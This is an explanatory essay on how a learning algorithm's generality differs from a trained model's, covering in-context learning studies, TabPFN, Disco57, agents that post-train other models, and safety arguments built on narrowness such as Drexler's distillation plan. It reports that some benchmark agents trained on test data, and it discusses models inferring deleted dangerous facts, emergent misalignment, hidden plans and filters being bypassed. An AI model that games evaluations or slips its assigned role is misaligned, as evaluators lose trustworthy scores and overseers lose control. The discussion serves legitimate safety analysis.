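| **Interface fits several tasks** | a Hex network given Misère Hex | MAV, AlphaViT |

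One cell is empty because a network cannot learn from data that it cannot take as input. AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go because its encoding cannot represent Go positions. The Hex network's failure at Misère Hex suggests that a wider encoding would not help unless the network also trained on games of Go.

The chess variant Horde uses the same board and pieces as ordinary chess, so the input planes of AlphaZero's chess network could represent its positions, and the network's output could represent its moves. If the network played Horde badly, the cause would be its training. The same would be true if a MuZero network trained on one Atari game played another badly, because MuZero's Atari networks share one input format.

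Even with a suitable interface, broader data produce a broader model only if the network can learn the tasks together. UniZero could receive all 26 Atari games and trained on all of them, but it played them worse on average than separate networks did. Whether this narrows its range depends on the threshold for competence. The joint network covers more games than any one separate network is likely to if the threshold is low, but it may cover only a few if the threshold is a human tester's score.

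## Trained models that learn new tasks

A network trained on several games can play each of them, but a new game usually requires more training. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a network that learned 41 Atari games, which its developers then fine-tuned to test it on five others. Some trained models can learn a new task from examples in their input, without further training. Others write and run code that trains a separate model for the task. In both cases, a trained model does work that the learning algorithm or its engineers did for AlphaZero.

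### A rule inferred from a few examples

Suppose a language model receives the text "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 8 →" and continues it with 17. The text does not state the rule, which is to double the number and add one. If the text is "3 → 8, 5 → 10, 10 → 15, 8 →" instead, the model continues with 13, because the rule is now to add five. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and only the input differs. This is called in-context learning. It does not change the model, so its effect lasts only while the examples are in the input. Without them, nothing in the input favors 17 over 13.

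A model's range contains the tasks it performs competently with its parameters unchanged. The doubling rule belongs to this range only if the examples count as part of the task, because "8 →" has no right answer by itself. Writing the range as R(m, k), where k is the number of examples the model receives, makes this explicit. The doubling rule is outside R(m, 0) but inside R(m, 3). AlphaZero's chess network has the same range for every k, because its input has no place for worked examples.

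It is less clear that the language model learned anything new. Its training text surely contained the doubling rule many times, so the examples may only have shown which familiar rule to apply. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that the overlap between a language model's training data and its test tasks is often hard to measure. A clear test of whether a trained model can learn a new task requires a network whose training tasks are all known.

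### From memorised tasks to unseen ones

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, generated their own tasks for such a test. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a random matrix and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labelled 7 in one task and 0 in another. A transformer read a series of labelled examples from one task and predicted the label of the next image. Training adjusted the transformer's parameters over many tasks, and they stayed fixed during testing.

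The outcome depended on the number of tasks:

- With few tasks, the network memorised them. It answered correctly from the first image and did not improve with more examples.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which of its training tasks it was facing. It improved as it read, but only on those tasks.
- With at least 2¹³ = 8,192 tasks, and a large enough network, it also improved on tasks it had never seen.

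All the tasks used the same digit images, so the network gained this ability from more ways of scrambling them, not from new images. Kirsch and colleagues also trained ordinary networks that received one image at a time, without examples. Larger versions could memorise more tasks, but none could handle a task it had not been trained on.

They then gave the transformer 99 examples from other image collections and asked it to label a 100th image. The table compares the transformer with a network that learns from the same number of examples by gradient descent, and with an LSTM, an older design that keeps a small memory as it reads a sequence. Random guessing would score about 10%.

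| | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, fixed parameters | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| LSTM, fixed parameters | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |

Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer only on scrambled images of digits, yet it learned to classify images of clothing faster than gradient descent did. On photographs, it was barely better than chance. Its accuracy rose to about 45% when they first passed the images through a network already trained on photographs. Whether photographs fall within the transformer's range therefore depends on how accurate it must be to count as competent and on what other components the deployed system includes.

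The LSTM's low scores show that varied data are not enough. Across several designs, the amount of memory available while reading the examples predicted success better than the number of parameters did. Too many tasks could also stall training. With small batches, some networks had learned almost nothing after 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the delay.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied a simpler problem, for which the best possible answer can be calculated. Each task is a linear rule, y = w · x plus random noise, and the network has to predict y for a new x from earlier pairs of x and y. During training, the rule always comes from a fixed list of M rules, but in testing it can be any linear rule.

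A one-dimensional example shows the difference between memorising and learning. Suppose the training list holds only the slopes 1 and −1. The input gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit a slope of 2, and asks for y at x = 3. A perfect memoriser weights each slope on its list by exp(−E / 2σ²), where E is the sum of its squared errors and σ² is the variance of the noise. Slope 1 has E = 1 + 4 = 5 and slope −1 has E = 9 + 36 = 45. With σ² = 0.25, as in the experiments, nearly all the weight falls on slope 1, so the memoriser answers 3. A general method called ridge regression calculates the slope directly:

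w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²) = 10 / 5.25 ≈ 1.9

It answers about 5.7, close to the correct 6.

Raventós and colleagues used rules with eight coefficients and up to 16 example pairs. Every network in the main comparison processed 128 million sequences, so training on more rules meant fewer sequences per rule. Networks trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like the memoriser. With more rules, their behaviour gradually approached that of ridge regression.

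They then kept the list of rules fixed and increased the number of sequences up to fourfold. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data could make the network more like the memoriser and worse at new rules. Above the threshold, the extra data made it more like ridge regression. Adding data without adding variety can therefore make a model narrower or broader, depending on how varied the data are.

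The threshold depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the data. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules. A stronger penalty on large parameter values lowered it but also made the model somewhat less accurate. The threshold rose with the number of coefficients, but only to about 2¹⁶ rules for 32 coefficients. That is a tiny sample of the possible rules, so a network trained on more rules than the threshold cannot be relying on a close match among its training rules. Such a network also scores slightly worse on its own training tasks than a perfect memoriser would.

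In this experiment, though, a new task only changes the coefficients in the same kind of equation, so the results are not evidence that the network could fit a curve. Kirsch and colleagues' tasks differ more, going from digits to clothing, but both still involve sorting images with the same input format.

Later work confirms the main effect and adds two conditions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in several settings, including a problem about drawing balls from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies how much of the space of rules the training tasks cover, rather than the number of tasks. Each rule is a direction on a sphere, and networks are trained on directions within a chosen angle of the north pole, then tested near the south pole. They passed this test once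 the angle reached about 120°, whatever the number of coefficients. On an ordinary sphere, that region covers three quarters of the surface. Training on a very large number of tasks may therefore not be enough if the tasks are similar.

The other condition is when training stops. Below the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' small networks first came closer to ridge regression and then drifted back towards memorising. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also describes such temporary generalisation and hypothesises that the drift never happens above a critical level of variety. Two networks near the threshold can therefore have the same learning algorithm and training tasks but differ in range because one trained for longer.

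### A fixed network that learns from tables

TabPFN uses in-context learning to make predictions from tables, such as a hospital's records of patients and their outcomes. Hollmann and colleagues published its main version in *Nature* in 2025. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes how an analyst ordinarily chooses a type of model, fits its parameters to the table, tunes its settings and tests it, and repeats these steps for each new table. With TabPFN, the analyst instead gives an already trained network the whole table along with the rows whose outcomes are unknown. The network predicts those outcomes in a single pass, without changing its parameters.

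*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) writes this as a function

Φ : (D, x) ↦ ŷ

where D is the table of known cases, x the new case and ŷ the prediction. Unlike the algorithm in m = A(D, b), TabPFN goes straight from the data to the predictions and produces no new model. For a list of tables, the range of TabPFN as a model, with the known rows as its examples, is the same as the range of the algorithm "give the table to TabPFN".

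TabPFN learned to do this from artificial tables. According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), these came from structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how some variables determine others. Patterns of this kind can occur in tables on unrelated subjects, such as patients and house prices. According to the same paper, methods based on decision trees long outperformed neural networks on tables, but networks like TabPFN now often match or beat them. The accuracy of these networks depends heavily on the number of known cases they receive.

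The artificial tables also limit what TabPFN can learn, because they do not include strategic data, in which people change their behaviour in response to the predictions. For example, a lender's records might fit the usual patterns until applicants discover which answers get a loan approved. TabPFN is a general learner only within the narrow field of tabular data. Its interface accepts only tables, so it is no use for writing or chess.

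Learning a new task now happens when the model is used rather than when it is trained. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that every prediction requires a pass over the whole table, and that part of the computation grows with the square of the number of rows. The *Nature* version suits tables of up to about 10,000 rows, according to *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025). A later model, TabICL, condenses each row before it compares rows, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives its limit as 500,000 rows and 500 columns. Another model, TabDPT, learned from real tables instead of artificial ones.

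### A learning rule discovered by machine

In the experiments with tables and images, the learned procedure is encoded in a network's parameters and works only on that network's input. Researchers have also used training to find an update rule, the part of a learning algorithm that determines how parameters change. Such a rule can then be used to train other networks. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues tried to learn a whole rule from experience, including parts people normally design, such as how to estimate the value of a situation.

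In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger attempt in *Nature*. They found one rule, Disco57, by training on the 57 Atari games. Its Atari score comes from the same games, according to Codesota's *Disco57*, a page in a database of test results. The score is 13.86 times the human reference level, averaged over the middle half of the results. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, says that Disco57 beat earlier rules designed by people. MuZero's 2,041% is a median, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

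The Atari score does not show that the rule works elsewhere, because the rule came from the same games. Better evidence is that it also transferred to three sets of environments that were not used to discover it: ProcGen, whose levels a program generates at random, the survival game Crafter, and NetHack, a complex dungeon game. When Oh, Farquhar and colleagues ran the search on a more diverse set of environments, it produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Google DeepMind's project page, *DiscoRL*, concludes that automated methods which improve with more data and computing power may lead the design of such algorithms in future.

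Using Disco57 on a new game still means training a network for that game. The rule transfers, so the learning algorithm is general in the same sense as AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's designers worked out a rule that suited three games, whereas the breadth of this algorithm came partly from data. Disco103 owes some of its breadth to a wider choice of environments.

### Base optimisers and learned optimisers

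*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced names for the levels involved when one learning process runs inside another. The *base optimiser* is the process that trains a model, usually a form of gradient descent, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to choose between possible models. If the trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches among possible outputs according to some objective, it is called a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser, and its objective is the *mesa-objective*. A process that produces a base optimiser is a *meta-optimiser*.

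| | What people designed | What training produced | What handles a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | the base optimiser | a network for one game | another training run |
| Disco57 | a meta-optimiser | a rule for a base optimiser | another training run with that rule |
| TabPFN | the base optimiser | a network that learns from tables | the same network, with a new table |

A network can learn in context without being a learned optimiser. Kirsch and colleagues count a network as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve with more examples, which can be tested without looking inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues define a learned optimiser by what happens inside it. Ridge regression finds the rule that minimises a certain error, but a network can give nearly the same answers without searching for that minimum. Some researchers have shown how a transformer's parameters could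 carry out gradient descent on the examples in its input. Raventós and colleagues caution that more experiments are needed to establish that trained transformers do this.

A learning algorithm and the model it trains can differ in generality as well as in objective. Gradient descent with the same base objective produced a model that memorised the rules when trained on a short list of them, but one that could learn new rules when the list was long. AlphaZero's base optimiser can train networks for several games, but none of those networks can learn another game. The generality of a training process therefore does not show how broadly the trained model can learn.

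### General models that train specialists

Language models can now write and run training code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do it. An *agent*, here a language model that can run commands on a computer, receives a small base model, which has only learned to continue text. The agent has ten hours on one H100, an AI chip, to raise the base model's score on one test. It has internet access but no starter code, and it chooses the data and training methods. The benchmark combines four base models with seven tests.

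In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It found a public dataset, filtered out problems that came from the test, and wrote a training script. Its first attempt, with about 203,000 examples, ran out of time, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples and raised Gemma's score from zero to 28.7%. A later attempt reached 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

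Averaged over all combinations, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their own developers had trained as assistants scored 51.1%. The base models scored 18.1% without any training when given a few worked examples in the input. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the base models the right answer format, as Rank and colleagues suggest.

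Agents sometimes beat the developers on single tests. One such test is function calling, which is turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on it, while Google's own version scored 67%. This result needs some caution because the same agent often trained on the function-calling test data, which the host website had labelled as training data. When Rank and colleagues caught a run doing this, they gave it the base model's score, but they acknowledge that their automated check can miss cases.

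More recent agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol with the base model Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.0% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 21.1% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Python functions | 6.1% | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 4.9% | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Creative writing | 0.4% | 13.6% | 49.2% |
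| Weighted average of all seven tests | 4.5% | 36.5% | 44.8% |

The developer's column gives one network's results on every test. The agent trains a new network for each test, so each row of its column describes a different network, and its results have the same form as AlphaZero's. Rank and colleagues say that ten hours of training for function calling alone makes a model more specialised and less general.

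Kaggle competitions, in which people compete to build the best model for a given dataset, offer a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's MLE-bench contains 75 of them and gives an agent 24 hours to work alone on each (*MLEvolve*, 2026). The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) earned a medal in 54 competitions in at least one of three runs. It had earned one in 35 of them within the first four hours, so its range grew with the time it had, as a learning algorithm's does. Counting the best of three runs makes the range look larger than a single run would.

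A model can be trained to train specialists. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of tasks for practicing post-training, which developers can use to build this skill into a model's parameters.

### Who gets credit for the specialist

On its *PostTrainBench* page, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, interprets the average score as a measure of the agent's broad competence at post-training. This competence is the ability to build specialist models, which is different from the ability to do what those models do. The distinction is easy to miss with function calling, because an agent that runs commands on a computer can already do something very similar.

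Video games separate the two abilities more clearly. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on games that keep running while the model thinks. The language model Qwen3.8-27B either played directly or wrote a program that read the screen and chose moves up to five times a second. The model revised the program between attempts but did not choose moves during play. The program did better than the model's own play on 20 of 31 tasks. It could therefore do some things that the model could not do when playing directly.

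Over all 170 tasks, the programs made 47.8% progress on average, compared with 30.9% for a small network trained to play games in general. The comparison favours the programs somewhat, since each could count its best result from up to eight one-minute attempts, while the network had one three-minute attempt. Qiu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra train the small network further on a single game, Stack. Astra built a simulator, prepared the data and revised the training procedure, but the gains were modest. A handwritten program could complete the tower in the simulator using the same screens, so a general model can fail to train a specialist for a task that a fairly simple program can do.

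Chollet's way of dividing credit between Deep Blue and its engineers also applies to agents that train models. Training a model for function calling is in the agent's range if the agent succeeds often enough within the stated time, but function calling itself is in the specialist's range. If builders got credit for everything their products can do, DeepMind's engineers would count as superhuman Go players. The agent also shares the credit for building the specialist with others. The agents in *PostTrainBench* relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, a standard method, and used existing software and public data, and the base model's developers had already done most of the training.

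Unlike a human engineer, an agent is a fixed model that anyone with access can run again on another task under the same conditions. Its choices of data and settings can therefore count as part of the learning algorithm A in m = A(D, b). Researchers can measure the combined range of the agent and the training it runs by giving the agent tasks its developers did not choose. If a company supplies such an agent with chips and time, the range of the deployed system can grow without any change to the agent's parameters.

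## What safety arguments can rest on

A learning algorithm and the model it trains can differ in generality, so anyone making a safety argument has to keep track of which one they mean. Some arguments about AI risk have premises about one and a conclusion about the other.

### Three arguments

The *fixed-model argument* concerns a single trained network:

1. The model is competent only at tasks in some domain.
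2. A particular harm requires competence at a task outside that domain.
3. Nobody will train the model further, and it will not learn new tasks in use.
4. Therefore the model cannot cause that harm by its own competence.

A safety argument can validly rest on the limits of a model's range R(m). If a harm requires a task t that is outside R(m), and R(m) does not change, then the model cannot perform t and so cannot cause that harm. For example, AlphaZero's chess network, despite its superhuman strength at chess, cannot talk someone into revealing a password because it cannot receive or produce sentences.

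The conclusion covers only harms that require competence. It does not cover a medical network that misses a tumour, because that harm comes from a lack of competence. The words "by its own competence" also exclude harm done by people or programs that use the model for one step of a larger plan.

The *safe-programme argument* goes from a product to the research behind it:

1. A research programme has produced only narrow models.
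2. A programme that has produced only narrow models will not produce a dangerous one.
3. Therefore the programme is safe.

The second premise is false. AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, but two months later nearly the same method had also produced champions at chess and shogi. A narrow product shows what the algorithm does with one dataset, A(D₁, b), but not what it would do with another, A(D₂, b). One could repair the argument by adding that the algorithm itself has a small range, or that its developers will only ever use certain data. The case for the programme's safety would then rest almost entirely on that added claim, not on the narrowness of past products. In Drexler's account of AI development, progress could become self-reinforcing while every product stays focused on one task, because the improvements come from the research process.

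The *dangerous-product argument* makes the reverse mistake:

1. A learning algorithm is general, and its range includes dangerous tasks.
2. A model can do whatever the algorithm that trained it can learn to do.
3. Therefore any model that the algorithm trains is dangerous.

The second premise here depends on confusing R(A, b) with R(m), and AlphaZero's chess network is a counterexample. It does follow that someone with the algorithm, suitable data and a large enough budget could train a dangerous model. That is a reason to pay attention to who has all three, and to test a model whose training data nobody knows.

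### Whether the data teach only the domain

The fixed-model argument depends on the model being competent only in its domain. That premise can fail because training data may teach things that no single example contains. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". One place was Paris, but no example identified it, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 examples per place, the fine-tuned models beat the baseline on questions about each place's name, country and food, without writing out any reasoning. Other models trained only on single coin flips could then state how biased the coin was.

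Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave enough hints for a model to recover the fact.

The experiment is weaker evidence about models that were narrow from the start, because GPT-3.5 had already learned the map of the world and what people eat in Paris. A network trained only on distances between numbered places might reconstruct the map, but it could not learn that one of the points is called Paris.

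This kind of inference is also unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in the same study. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that several models were poor at combining facts from their training to infer new ones, even when the facts were adjacent in the data. But GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on every task that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, so the failures of 2024 models are weak evidence that later models will fail too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that models can also infer what behaviour their developers are training them to display.

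The source of training data can matter as much as its subject. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a language model, instructed to be obsessed with cats, continued sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, sometimes took on the obsession, although anyone inspecting the data would have seen only numbers. As the paper's title indicates, the effect may depend on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. The second model also acquired only a preference, which is much less than competence in a new domain. Still, a list of training documents is only indirect evidence of what a model has learned, so developers also need to test the model itself.

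### Harm inside the domain

The fixed-model argument does not rule out harms within the model's domain. A network trained only to find flaws in software is narrow, but it may be good at breaking into computers. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discusses AI systems that each perform one bounded task. He summarizes Drexler's views, including the possibility that early systems of this kind could massively disrupt financial markets. A trading program would need no skill outside trading to do this.

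An argument that a model is safe because it is narrow is incomplete unless it names a harm the model cannot cause. For example, someone can check the claim that a model cannot write a computer virus because it can only output chess moves.

### Learning after release

The premise that the model will learn nothing new can be false even if its parameters never change. Because of in-context learning, a language model's range has to include whatever it can do when given as many examples as its input will hold. If the deployed system saves notes and returns them to the model later, what the model learned in one session can last into the next. An agent with access to chips can also train a second model to do what the agent cannot.

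A developer can satisfy the premise for AlphaZero's chess network just by stopping its training. For a language model that can run commands on a computer, the developer must also control its inputs, memory and tools.

### Drexler's 2015 proposal

Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) sets out a detailed plan for making safety depend on what a learner knows. Drexler assumed that AI systems can already build better AI systems, that nobody understands how these systems work inside, that competition ensures people will use them, and that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. He wanted to get superhuman answers from this technology without creating an agent that has broad knowledge of the world and plans of its own.

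The plan begins by asking an AI to make a system smaller instead of smarter:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The initial AI appears twice because it rewrites a copy of itself. MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the most compact description of a system. The tasks test whether the rewritten system can still learn many subjects from suitable lessons. Suppose one version takes up ten gigabytes and contains a Chinese dictionary, while another takes up one gigabyte and does not. If both learn Chinese equally well from lessons, the smaller one scores better on the metric, so distillation removes the dictionary.

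Drexler expected distillation to remove most knowledge that a learner could acquire later. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space, and nobody can work it out from first principles. The same is true of history, much of biology, and chemistry that depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. Some mathematics and logic would remain because learning requires them. He pointed to infants as evidence that a general ability to learn language does not require knowing any particular words.

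Specific plans for acting in the world would disappear too, because they contain facts that a learner does not need. One objection is that a hostile system might hide a plan in the parts it uses for learning. Drexler replied that distillation could replace those parts with new, compact ones, so developers could discard the old parts without understanding them. He also assumed that developers could return to a checkpoint saved before the system became dangerous.

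Developers would then make many copies of the distilled learner and expand them. They would tutor each copy first in general learning skills and then in a speciality such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft. They would also control and record the information each copy received, which Drexler called *knowledge metering*. Several other techniques would narrow the specialists further.

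| Technique | What it limits | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation of the learner | knowledge before tutoring | competence only in the domain |
| Knowledge metering | knowledge gained from tutoring | competence only in the domain |
| Second distillation, after tutoring | leftover knowledge and the ability to learn | competence only in the domain; no further learning |
| Restart from a checkpoint | what the specialist keeps from one task to the next | no further learning |
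| Fixed interface | the tasks it can receive and the answers it can give | competence only in the domain |

None of these techniques supports the premise that the harm requires competence outside the domain. That depends on which specialities people choose.

A narrow specialist usually solves only part of a problem, so Drexler expected developers to link several together. In his example of an engineering system, one program discusses a design with the user in words and sketches, and another turns the result into a formal specification. Other programs generate designs and test them in simulation. Only the programs that deal with the user need human language. A curator stores good designs in a catalogue, so the system can build up engineering knowledge even if every specialist starts each task from the same state.

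Drexler acknowledged weaknesses in this plan. Developers can control what a specialist receives more easily than what it infers. In some fields the limits of inference would be clear, but for informal knowledge of the world he thought they might be "extraordinarily hard to judge". A specialist can also learn about apparently unrelated matters from its tasks. For example, it could infer something about customers from a stream of orders for engine parts. Restarting from a checkpoint stops such clues from accumulating, but the specialist can still use them within a single task.

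Specialists that are safe separately can form a risky system when linked. Suppose a harm requires three skills, and each of three specialists has one of them. The fixed-model argument holds for each specialist, but the linked system has all three skills. Drexler concluded that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, and that even a system built to his template could be dangerous, because circuit design and strategic planning lie on the same continuum of finding means to an end. The Future of Humanity Institute, which published his report, said in its announcement that the range of safe applications remained an open question.

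The proposal also shows why the safe-programme argument fails. A laboratory's specialists could all be harmless while it also keeps a compact learner that can master almost any subject. Thieves who copied this distilled learner could teach it whatever they liked, instead of getting only a single skill such as theorem proving.

Today's language models acquired their general abilities along with an enormous amount of knowledge. TabPFN and the transformer that Kirsch and colleagues trained on scrambled digits suggest that such abilities can be separated from knowledge to some extent. Both models learn with very little knowledge of the world, but each handles only one kind of input.

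### Language models trained only on old texts

Several groups now train language models only on texts from before a certain date. They do this to study history or forecasting, but the results are also a large-scale test of knowledge metering because they show how well a limit on training data works. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, lists many other examples, including a series with a new model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

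Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English texts from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin on text from the web, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

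Levine and colleagues then gave pairs of old-text and web-trained models a few sample programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. The old-text models did far worse, solving only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to a sample. One sample moved every letter forward by five places in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

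The same network design produced a model that programs well from one dataset and a model that programs very poorly from another, which is good evidence against the dangerous-product argument. Errors in the scanned texts probably explain part of the gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on machine-scanned text got only 30% of the benefit that human transcriptions gave for the same amount of computation, or 70% after simple cleaning. The weaker model's few successes also show that a model can learn a little about a subject that its training data should not contain.

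Keeping later information out of the training data proved difficult. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still reproduce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also reproduce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can have modern introductions or the wrong date, and newer scanning software sometimes inserts modern facts.

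In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, a model trained on texts from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and built a new tokenizer from the old texts alone. They also controlled the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions, because ordinary examples would bring in modern language. Every word in a sample answer had to come from a historical passage or a short list of function words such as "the". A modern language model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

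To test the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The score is

bits per byte = −ln P / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

where P is the probability the model gives to the description. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ scores 0.8, and one with a probability of 2⁻¹⁶⁰ scores 1.6. Models trained on old texts gave higher scores to events after their cutoff, while the scores of a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

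The test shows that the cutoff works on average, but a safety argument may need more, because a single leaked document could contain the fact that matters. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leaks remains difficult. Excluding a dangerous subject is harder than excluding everything after a certain date, because most documents are dated, but no label marks every passage that would help someone make a weapon.

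### The services model after language models

In his 2019 report, Drexler described advanced AI as a growing collection of task-focused services, including the service of developing new services. This fitted his view that learning and competence can be separated.

In 2023, after GPT-4's release, Drexler reviewed his report. He thought language models strengthened the case for separating learning from competence, because they had learned a great deal without acting in the world. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but developers were using one general technology for many services and adapting it to each through fine-tuning and instructions.

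He accepted that this weakened his argument that a single general agent would be much more complex than a set of services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. He warned that language models, which can imitate many kinds of people, could readily act out the worst kinds of behaviour.

This change affects the fixed-model argument. If one of Drexler's 2015 theorem provers is safe, that is because it lacks the knowledge to do anything else. A language model that proves theorems has much of that knowledge, so its safety depends on whether it stays within its assigned role. Drexler had also defended this kind of safety, using the example of machine translation, where broad knowledge of the world improves a program that still only translates. That argument may be sound, but it depends on how the system behaves, and the fixed-model argument's premise about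 competence is false for such a system.

In 2019, Ngo already doubted that services would stay separate. Many tasks draw on the same abilities, so he expected developers to combine services into one system. That system would be more efficient if it could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo argued that such a system would be the kind of general AI that safety researchers worry about, rather than a service. In-context learning already gives language models a limited ability to pick up new tasks without retraining.

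Ngo also argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Combining them well may require an overseer with broad knowledge and long-term plans, which would bring back the danger that separate services were supposed to avoid. But he broadly agreed with Drexler that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system existed.

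*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply written more than four years after the 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), gives an economic reason for developers to share one general model. In its example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general base model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Automating ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion if each were done from scratch, but about $1.01 trillion with the shared model.

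In the reply's account, products would still be specialised, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers would fine-tune the base model for a task and then compress it as far as they could. This resembles Drexler's second distillation, but a developer who only wants to save money has no reason to check which knowledge the compression removed. Most products would also be built from a few base models and could inherit their flaws.

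### Four sources of narrowness

A model's interface, its training data, fine-tuning or instructions can each make it narrow. These limits fail in different ways.

| Source | Example | What would have to change for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | AlphaZero's chess network | someone changes the input and output formats and trains the network on a new task |
| Absent data | a language model trained on texts from before 1931 | the missing knowledge leaks in, the model infers it, or someone supplies it |
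| Fine-tuning | a language model fine-tuned for customer service | an unusual request brings out an older ability, or someone fine-tunes the model again |
| Instructions | a general assistant told to discuss only banking | a user asks for something else and the assistant complies |

An interface is a strong limit if the network was trained with it from the start. AlphaZero's chess network never received a Go position, so it has no hidden skill at Go. A filter around a general model is a weaker limit, because the model still has the skills, and anyone who gets past the filter can use them. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a filter that learns what normal requests look like and rejects or redirects the rest. The paper warns that the filter may let through some requests from outside the domain and recommends it as one of several layers of defence.

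Fine-tuning can make a model better at one job while leaving many of its other abilities in place, but it can also change the model's behaviour far outside the new data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied cases in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* where fine-tuning on a narrow dataset made models behave badly, though unevenly, on a broad range of questions. They could predict detailed results from the model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the narrow fine-tuning. The effects of narrow fine-tuning therefore depend partly on the broad model it starts from.

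Instructions are the easiest limit to break. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that none of the language models it tested reliably refused requests outside their assigned purpose, though reminders in the prompt helped substantially. Failures can occur without an attacker, because people sometimes ask for tasks outside a system's purpose without realising it (*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, 2024).

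The fixed-model argument works only if the model cannot perform the harmful task, for example because it lacks the necessary interface or data. Fine-tuning and instructions mostly affect what a capable model does, so a safety case based on them needs evidence that the model keeps to its role, even when users try to make it do something else.

### Publishing a model and publishing an algorithm

Publishing a model means releasing its trained parameters, usually called its weights, while publishing an algorithm means releasing the training procedure in enough detail for others to run it on data they choose. Someone who downloads a chess network can use it to play strong chess immediately. With AlphaZero's algorithm, they would have to train a network first, but they could train it to play Go instead of chess.

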